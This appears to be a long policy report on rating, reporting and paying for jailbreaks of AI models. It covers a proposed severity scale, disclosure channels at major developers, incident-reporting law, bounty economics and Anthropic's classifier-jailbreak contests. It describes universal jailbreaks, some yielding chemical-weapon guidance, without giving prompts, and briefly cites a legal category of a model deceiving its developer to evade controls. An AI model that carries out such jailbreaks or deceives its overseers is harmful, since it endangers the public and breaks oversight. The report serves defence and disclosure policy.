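Anthropic argued that the dispute had been harder to resolve because the industry had no agreed measure of jailbreak severity. Without one, developers can't agree on which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have no standard for when to step in. The company started drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned.

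The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
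| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

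Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good a person has to be at prompting AI models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to sort good answers from bad ones still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total gives an initial level that staff may raise but can't lower. They might raise it because a single output is severe enough to require a response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others that are still open.

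The floor should stop a developer from lowering an awkward result after the calculation, but it doesn't prevent low scores on the axes. A developer that scores the capability gain at zero never gets to the step of adding the scores, and Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the capability gain.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it was shown to do. An assessor who shared the administration's view would consider what else the technique might unlock and could rate it much higher. The two sides could have used the scale to identify where they disagreed, but not to settle who was right.

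### When the same output stops counting

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw at different dates. In the examples set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak is serious. In the present-day example, the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, although the model has done the same thing each time. SecurityBrief New Zealand explains that a technique counts as severe under the framework only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

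A later assessment can still produce a lower score, because the floor limits only what staff can do with one assessment. Each severity level therefore needs a date, and a developer that never reassesses old findings will gradually accumulate ratings that are too high.

The moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since a company gains little by hiding something that every scanner can find. But if one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking every comparable model falls. The AI Security Leaderboard found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each. If a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool, a better-protected company could cite that rival to give its own jailbreaks a low score. Each rating could be accurate while the total danger to the public increased.

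### Can a discoverability score keep up?

Amazon's technique seems to qualify for both the highest and the lowest score on the discoverability axis in Anthropic's draft, because Kahn reports that Moussouris found the technique simple, but on 11 June it was still in a private report. The draft doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

Any score an assessor gave the jailbreak on 11 June would soon have been wrong, because the technique's discoverability went from arguably zero to the maximum in four days. By 15 June, Moussouris had published a detailed description of the technique and the press had repeated it. The description was of limited use because Fable 5 had gone offline late on 12 June, and Anthropic had the new classifier by the time the model returned. Had the model stayed online, the publicity might have caused more misuse than Amazon's original discovery.

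Jailbreaks can spread that fast without news coverage. In the earlier model of adoption, the faster jailbreak reached half of its potential users within five days, whereas the Anarchy prompts took months to spread beyond Discord. A score based only on current availability would be the same for both on the first day.

A better score would estimate how available the technique is likely to become before the developer can fix the fault. Suppose a secret technique has a 5% chance each day of leaking or being found by someone else. It would then have a 90% chance of still being secret after two days, 49% after two weeks and 21% after a month. A discoverability score of zero would be reasonable for a fault the developer can fix in two days, but badly misleading for one that takes a month. The 5% is invented, and nobody has good data on how often people rediscover jailbreaks. But FAR.AI built its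 jailbreaks mostly from published material, so other people can combine the same material without a leak.

The error could also give a secret jailbreak more time to leak. A low discoverability score can lower a jailbreak's overall severity level, and Anthropic promises immediate preliminary measures only for the most severe class, so a fix may take longer.

### Diffusion and the other CNAS criteria

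CNAS proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak on 26 June, before Anthropic had published its own. Two of them closely match Anthropic's axes. "Universality" corresponds to breadth, though it also covers jailbreaks that work across several subjects, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. "Unlocks" is close to capability gain, since it depends partly on whether people could get the dangerous content elsewhere.

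Anthropic's scale has no separate equivalent of "depth", which records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts as an agent. Depth would clearly distinguish the two stages of the UK AI Security Institute's attack on Fable 5. The attack worked on single questions within hours, and the institute extended it to agentic tasks within days. An assessor using Anthropic's scale would have to record this difference under capability gain or ease of weaponisation.

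"Diffusion", the counterpart of discoverability, is a better way to judge Amazon's technique. It measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, so a simple technique can score highly even if its finder tells no one. It also has intermediate steps, with CNAS distinguishing one sophisticated team from less capable groups that share methods, and a published technique from a published prompt. The last distinction is useful because a reader can paste a prompt immediately but may need skill to apply a general description.

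A measurement of how far a jailbreak has spread applies only to the time it was taken, and only the developer can make one well. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. The model had been public for only about three days at the time of the order, so those records should have covered all of its public use. Searching them for Amazon's technique could have given some evidence of whether anyone else had used it. For an older model, a 30-day record could miss the earliest uses.

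### Who should do the judging?

CNAS wants the government to have a permanent procedure instead of improvising. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet model providers every month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and authorise any public disclosure. Depending on the assessment, officials could call for a patch, a broader correction, access only for users with verified identities, or a complete shutdown. They could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

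Testing the jailbreak on other models is the step that would have mattered most in June. Anthropic did this itself, but it had an obvious interest in the result. If CAISI had done it before the order, the government would have known whether weaker models could find the same flaws. Testing variants of the jailbreak could also have shown whether the technique unlocked anything more dangerous. But CNAS sets no deadlines for these steps, and officials who believe a foreign group is already using a jailbreak may not wait for the results. The power to authorise disclosure would also need limits, because outside researchers could no longer use publication to pressure a slow developer.

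Anthropic has promised the government some of what such a process would need. It will give officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it has opened a public reporting programme.

The government's own rules are less visible. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in early August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that the White House is not publicly releasing what appears to be the same framework. Testing a model's abilities also differs from judging a jailbreak, so the framework may not settle when the government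 would order another shutdown.

### The scale since July

Anthropic has begun to use the scale's vocabulary, reporting, for example, that it found no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. The idea has also spread beyond the company. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The headline lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The headline doesn't mention the fourth, discoverability, but the proposal may still include it.

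Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from the history of software scoring. CVSS describes only how bad a flaw could be, and Rapid7 found that attackers use very few severe flaws, so security teams also need EPSS to estimate how likely an attack is. A third system, SSVC, recommends how urgently to act. The CJS scale combines potential harm and ease of access in one total, so a severe jailbreak known to one researcher and a milder one known to thousands could receive the same level even though they need different responses.

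A shared scale also doesn't settle who assigns the scores. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that his organization tests models for many of the leading developers before release, but that developers still contest the severity of its findings and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards. An outsider without those contacts would have even less influence over the rating.

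## Where can someone who finds a failing safeguard report it?

Amazon could report its finding about Fable 5 directly to Anthropic and the White House. Most people who find a failing safeguard have no such contacts, so they depend on whatever reporting route the developer offers. Developers' reporting rules generally treat a safeguard that has gotten worse the same as one that was always weak. Many exclude jailbreaks altogether because companies wrote the rules for ordinary software flaws.

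### How coordinated disclosure works

CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has accepted reports of software flaws since 1988. It is most useful when a maker won't answer or a flaw affects several makers. Its staff contact the affected makers privately and arrange an embargo, a limited period of secrecy for preparing a fix. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and finders could still warn other affected parties in private. After the embargo, CERT/CC publishes a notice, so no maker can keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* lets finders use a pseudonym and decline public credit.

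Some governments now require parts of the reporting process. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have a disclosure policy, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places a similar duty on software makers.

People who test someone else's system also need legal protection, because they may break its terms of use or the US copyright law against getting around technical locks. Many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and report them. The promise binds only the company that makes it. It may also exclude jailbreaks, which could leave testers unprotected when they break the developer's usage rules by asking a model for forbidden help.

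### How many AI companies accept jailbreak reports?

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, up to August 2025. Ninety-six of them (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked one. But just 48 of the 264 mentioned AI-specific flaws, 11 mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those 11 accepted jailbreak reports.

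The sample came from product lists compiled by the research firm Gartner, and it includes many companies that don't make their own models. A company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to fix a jailbreak, but it could still pass the report on.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding some AI flaws. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, seven considered the behaviour normal for a model, and five said the behaviour couldn't be reproduced reliably. Reproducibility is a poor test for jailbreaks because an attacker can retry an unreliable prompt.

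Legal protection was more common in policies that mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of them, compared with 18% of the others.

### What the leading developers offer

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that, of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, they found no safe way to report directly to a developer outside its bounty programme. Both men find jailbreaks and would benefit from better terms, but the developers' policies support most of what they wrote.

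| Developer and subject | Route for a jailbreak report | Secrecy and publication | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5 | No secrecy agreement; finder may publish once timing is agreed, and may tell other developers | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | Secrecy agreement; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix | August 2026 |
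| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | Email address | Unclear | May 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology | Private bounty programme, for accepted applicants | Secrecy agreement | July 2026 |
| OpenAI, other jailbreaks | Outside the public bounty programme, with possible exceptions | No specific terms for jailbreaks | March 2026 |
| Google | Buttons and forms inside its products | No specific terms for jailbreaks | August 2026 |
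| xAI | Email address | No specific terms for jailbreaks | August 2026 |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | No specific terms for jailbreaks | August 2026 |

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme comes closest to coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company opened the programme because of pressure after the June shutdown. Their reason is that its programme for weapons is much more restrictive, though the danger there is about as great. Anthropic announced the cybersecurity programme only for Fable 5 and has since released Fable 5.1.

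Outsiders who find a weapons jailbreak can report it to Anthropic by email without joining a programme or signing anything. In the rules of its ordinary bug bounty, dated 7 May 2026, the company excludes jailbreaks but asks anyone who finds one to email enough detail to reproduce it.

The protection that finder would have is less clear. Under the same rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, offers a safe harbour and lets finders report similar flaws to other companies. Jailbreaks are outside the programme, so none of these promises clearly applies to them. Anthropic also asks finders to tell nobody about a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may. It sets no deadline for this, whereas Google has a 90-day rule for software flaws.

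In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for reporting safety problems, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent, but excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI decides case by case whether to reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A regression might qualify more easily than an ordinary jailbreak, because restoring the previous version is a specific fix.

In July, OpenAI turned a temporary biology bounty into a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). It now accepts applications all year, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave had wanted every developer to do. But testing of GPT-5.5 under the programme ended on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope, so the programme would not have covered an August update that weakened GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. Someone who finds a failure by chance must also apply, be accepted and sign the agreement before reporting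 it there, which adds to the reporting lag.

Finders can instead report to 0DIN, an outside company whose *Program Scope* includes jailbreaks of many companies' models. But as described earlier, 0DIN's paying customers see its reports long before the public does.

### The cost of secrecy

A secrecy agreement is clearly useful when a jailbreak gives weapons instructions and the developer has no fix yet. People disagree about how much the agreement should cover and how long it should last.

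Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants therefore can't publish how long a repair took, even when the jailbreak no longer works. It is also unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a private report could lead one company to fix its model while the others remain exposed.

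Some finders won't accept such terms. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 programme, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent even if OpenAI rejected their submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers publish on X instead. They propose a narrower agreement that would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

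This would remove most of the objections, though even a general description could help others find a variant if the developer has blocked only one prompt.

### Google's argument

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its rewards for years. Google (2023) listed them as out of scope when a user produces forbidden or false content in their own session, and directed such reports to a separate channel. The company kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI reward programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's view that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google prefers that users report these issues through its products and include details of the model and the conversation.

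Piao and colleagues quote two of Google's reasons: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google has also said that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

The point about the user's own session makes sense for stolen data, where the usual victim is another customer, but not for weapons instructions or images like Grok's, which put people outside the conversation at risk.

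Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that repairs need not take long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' tests of rapid retraining, described earlier, support this claim for variants of a known attack. Google is probably right that some underlying weaknesses take much longer to repair. But that doesn't justify refusing a detailed report, because a developer can block the known versions of an attack while it works on the underlying weakness.

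Google's argument is also mainly about whether to pay for reports, and Google could decline to pay and still give finders a proper place to send them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two existing channels, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither had a place to explain a jailbreak method. The button gave no acknowledgement, and the form came with a warning that Google might take no action. These channels may be adequate for reporting a single bad answer, but a report of a universal jailbreak needs to describe the method.

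### A report that drew no reply

xAI directs jailbreak reports to its safety team's email address and promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to take every report seriously. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

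This is one person's experience, and xAI may have read the report and fixed the jailbreak without replying, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know. A finder who hears nothing can't tell whether to send more evidence, warn other companies or go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Kuszmar had the same problem with OpenAI over the Time Bandit jailbreak and went to CERT/CC.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a developer acknowledges a dangerous jailbreak and someone later uses it to cause harm, the victims could cite the acknowledgement as evidence of negligence. That gives companies a motive to avoid a written record, but there is no evidence that this was xAI's motive, and an understaffed safety team would produce the same silence.

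### One report for many developers

Researchers have tried to create a better way to report flaws. Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better systems for sharing findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Some of them had already argued for legal protection for good-faith AI research. Their work led to FLARE-AI, a free online tool released on 1 July 2026.

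Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents before building their own. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight shared reports with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Developers said a useful report identifies the model's version, how the user reached it (through the website or another company's product, for example) and the user's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. This makes it especially hard for staff to tell whether a safeguard has stopped working or has always had the weakness.

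FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the tool stops the report and directs the user to the proper authorities, because even holding them as evidence can be a crime. For other flaws, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a detailed report can use up to 30. The user can download the finished report or choose which developers, coordinators and databases receive it, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

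The standard format could save a lot of work. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. At its release, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers who tested early versions used them to report real flaws, but its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

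One route leads to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling reports. Staff review the flaw and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE and publish a notice. This helps when several models share a weakness, because the finder doesn't need to know which other models to test.

The way to report to the US government changed soon after the launch. CISA scheduled its own system, VINCE-NT, for 17 September 2026, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) warned that all reports to CISA would have to go through it after 17 November. People can still use the older system to report to CERT/CC.

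Wider sharing also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten organisations receive a working jailbreak and each has a 1% chance of leaking it before a fix. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10%. That risk may be worth accepting if all ten run vulnerable models, but not if most of them have no role in the fix. A finder could reduce the risk by sending the full prompt only to the developers and a general description to everyone else.

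### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share jailbreaks with each other under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum doesn't publish how often they do so. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass outside reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

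Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over this work. It would accept reports all year, judge their severity by a common standard and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the developers time to repair their models, after which finders could publish their findings and receive credit. Participating developers would pay for the finders' rewards.

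The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people reported for each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. These figures would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence on exposure windows. For a regression, the clearinghouse would also need the developer to disclose when it shipped the faulty change.

The figures could also mislead if developers were free to ignore the clearinghouse, because a company that accepted few reports would appear to have few jailbreaks. The proposal includes identity checks, which make sense for people handling weapons information but would deter finders who work under pseudonyms, such as Pliny the Liberator.

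No clearinghouse for jailbreaks exists yet. An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a federal one for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. But it might not handle jailbreaks, particularly those that concern biology or sexual images.

### What the law requires developers to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly require a report after serious harm, not after someone discovers a weakness. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. The office must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

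California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from tampering with a model's weights, stealing them or losing control of the model. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Neither a user's jailbreak nor a classifier that stops working after an update fits that category.

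New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Longpre and colleagues point to a separate duty for high-risk systems in Article 73 of the Act. For both duties, a serious incident is one that has led, directly or indirectly, to certain harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

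Grok's images of undressed women might count as a breach of fundamental rights. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would not, because the testers harmed nobody. These laws generally wouldn't require a developer to report a regression that it finds in its own logs and fixes before anyone is hurt.

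## Do bounties bring findings to developers before they are abused?

A reporting channel helps only if reports arrive before somebody abuses the failure. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it wrote that it wants to work with its safety partners to find major jailbreaks first and fix them before malicious actors can use them. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, which brings more honest people into the search. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often they report a flaw before someone abuses it. Studies of software bounties mostly count flaws and dollars, and the AI contests have tested new safeguards, not regressions.

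### A race, then a wait

Suppose honest finders discover a particular gap at an average rate of a per day, and abusers at a rate of b per day. The developer needs d days to fix the gap after a report. For the fix to come before any abuse, an honest finder has to get there first. The chance of that is the honest finders' share of the combined rate, a/(a + b). Abusers must then find nothing for another d days, which has a chance of e^(−bd), as in the earlier formula for the wait. If the rates are constant, the abusers' past failures don't change their chances over the next few days, so the two chances multiply:

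chance that no abuse precedes the fix = a / (a + b) × e^(−b × d)

In an invented example, b is 0.6, so abusers need 1.7 days on average. A bounty raises a from 0.2 to 0.6.

| | No bounty (a = 0.2) | Bounty (a = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| An honest finder is first | 25% | 50% |
| No abuse before a five-day fix | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| No abuse before a half-day fix | 19% | 37% |

The bounty doubles the chance of avoiding abuse whatever the repair time, and the faster fix multiplies it by 15, so together they multiply it by 30. Payment alone can raise the chance only so far, because even if honest finders reported the gap the moment it opened, a five-day fix would leave a 5% chance of avoiding abuse, compared with 74% for a half-day fix.

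Even when a bounty fails to prevent abuse, it can shorten it. The fix arrives after 1/a + d days on average. The first abuse or the fix, whichever comes first, arrives after (1 − P)/b days on average, where P is the chance from the formula above. The difference is the average number of days of abuse. With a five-day fix, the bounty cuts this average from 8.4 days to 5.0, and with a half-day fix, from 4.1 to 1.1. The bounty saves about three days in both cases, so it helps even a developer that is slow to fix flaws.

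All these numbers assume that honest finders report at once, that the developer learns of the gap only from them, that the fix works completely and that the groups search independently. They also assume that the bounty does not change b, which is doubtful, because anyone who sees the reward advertised learns that there may be something to find. If the publicity also raised b from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance with a half-day fix would be about 26%, still higher than without a bounty. With a five-day fix it would be 0.4%, about a third of the chance without a bounty.

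A developer could estimate both parts of the formula from its own logs. For each report, staff could search past conversations for earlier abuse using the same method. The share of reports with no earlier abuse would estimate a/(a + b). A second search, covering the days between the report and the fix, would show how often abusers started using the method before it was fixed.

### What the money buys in software

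Google and Mozilla were among the first companies to run large bounty programs, for the browsers Chrome and Firefox. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of each program.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Cost per bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
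| Share of patched flaws in security notices that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Chrome got more than two and a half times as many paid reports as Firefox for nearly the same money. Mozilla paid a fixed sum for each flaw, while Google usually paid little but occasionally a lot, so the chance of a large reward may have attracted people. Firefox had far more critical flaws, and some of its more expensive reports may have been worth more.

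Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared well with the cost of hiring full-time researchers. SecurityWeek reported their estimate that bounties can be two to hundreds of times as cost-effective. Most recipients had received only one reward, and few could have lived on the income. The companies paid only for results, so finders earned nothing for unsuccessful searches. These findings don't show whether an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaws.

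#### Why finders move on

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme gets about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% after a year. Some programmes were exceptions, including Twitter's, which received reports at an almost constant rate.

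The decline makes sense for a finder who wants to earn money. Within one programme, a finder's total reward grew as about k^1.40, where k is the number of flaws found, but the frequency of reaching the k-th flaw fell as k^−1.85. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore shrank as k^−0.45. Across all programmes, the expected payoff grew slightly, as k^0.19. A finder can therefore expect to earn more by taking the easier flaws in one programme and then moving to the next.

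Maillart and colleagues also found that existing programmes received fewer reports in months when new ones opened, about 1.2 fewer each for every new programme in their simplest model. Sridhar and Ng (2021) had access to a large private dataset from HackerOne, where Ng worked. According to the summary that Agyemang reproduces, they found that new programmes made only a marginal difference. Competition between programmes may therefore matter less than running out of easy flaws to find.

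Higher pay doesn't bring many more reports either. Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, so raising rewards by 10% brings 1% to 2% more valid reports. If the upper figure held at any scale, tripling the reports, as the bounty did in the invented example, would require rewards 243 times as high, which no company would pay. Opening a programme where none existed, or inviting more people to one, is a much more plausible way to triple the reports. Maillart and colleagues' data support this, since doubling the number of finders went with about 2.1 times as many flaws found.

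Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses three other ways to keep good finders: invitation-only programmes, payments that rise with each valid report, and grants for people who may find nothing. It objects that a company doing all this might as well hire consultants to review its code, and that newcomers can't earn an invitation without a chance to build a reputation. Trail of Bits sells such reviews, but the comparison is fair because a small, vetted group bound by a secrecy agreement has much in common with a contracted red team. Such a group also lacks the size and variety of the crowd that makes bounties productive.

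### Would an attacker have found the same flaw?

A bounty prevents abuse only if someone would otherwise have abused the reported flaw. Researchers study this through rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same flaw. Two large studies from 2017 found very different rediscovery rates.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 software exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. They counted the underlying flaws that outsiders had since found and disclosed. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often two parties had reported the same flaw.

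| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose flaws | A private group's secret stock | Flaws reported to the makers |
| What counts as rediscovery | Outsiders find and disclose a flaw in the stock | A second party reports the flaw |
| Main result | 5.7% in a year | 12.7% overall |
| Range | 0.87% in 90 days to 40% over 14 years | 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

Much of the difference comes from who was searching. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who develop exploits privately look for different flaws, and use different methods, from people who report flaws publicly. Bounty hunters often use the same automatic tools on the same programs, so they find the same flaws more often. Herr and Ablon (2017) also pointed out in a joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the choice of time interval can greatly change the collision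 rate.

Automatic testing inflated the first version of the Harvard figures. The security policy blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) found that most of the Chrome duplicates in the published data came from fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail. Often the same fuzzer had found the same flaw repeatedly. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, accepted the criticism and removed the duplicates that a machine or a single person had produced. The revised rate for Chrome was about three percentage points lower, though the count still includes cases where Google's own fuzzer was one of two separate finders.

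For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. At Android's rediscovery rate, this means that at least 13% of flaws were found again within a month. Repairs may explain part of this clustering, because few people have a reason to report a flaw after the maker has fixed it.

A 5.7% chance of rediscovery in a year corresponds to a b of about 0.00016 a day, less than a three-thousandth of the 0.6 in the invented example. For a flaw rediscovered that rarely, a 90-day repair would nearly always finish in time, and a faster one would help very little. But the second finders in both studies were mostly people who disclosed or reported what they found. The studies would miss attackers who kept quiet, so the true b could be higher.

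Jailbreaks could well have a much higher b than secret software flaws, because many people search the same few models, each attempt needs only a prompt, and much of the raw material is already public. But a weakly protected model has so many gaps that two people may never find the same one. FAR.AI's expert assembled 385 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, and paying for one of them would have done almost nothing for safety unless the fix also stopped the others. Ablon and Bogart make the same point about software, arguing that if flaws are dense, disclosing one benefits the public only modestly. Bounties should therefore help most with models whose gaps are already scarce, or when developers' repairs close a whole family of jailbreaks.

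### Anthropic's contests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two contests to jailbreak early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. In the first, an invited group had two months to find a universal jailbreak of a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The reward was up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and none succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

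Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it. The 339 who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the contest. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

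| | Invited contest | Public contest, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus one borderline |
| Money | Up to $15,000 offered | $55,000 paid to four winners |

The invited contest could have ended without a universal jailbreak by chance, so its result doesn't show that the prototype was stronger. At the 2025 rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour contest would find none 44% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's later classifiers in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, which CNAS presents as the first result of its kind. That could also be chance, since at the same rate 1,700 hours would produce none 63% of the time. These estimates treat everyone's hours as equal, although an hour of a specialist's work surely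 counts for more.

The public contest provides little evidence about the effect of money. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The successes came three days later, but by then participants had also had three more days to learn. The $55,000 in prizes averages about $15 an hour over the 3,700 hours, and only four of the 339 participants earned anything.

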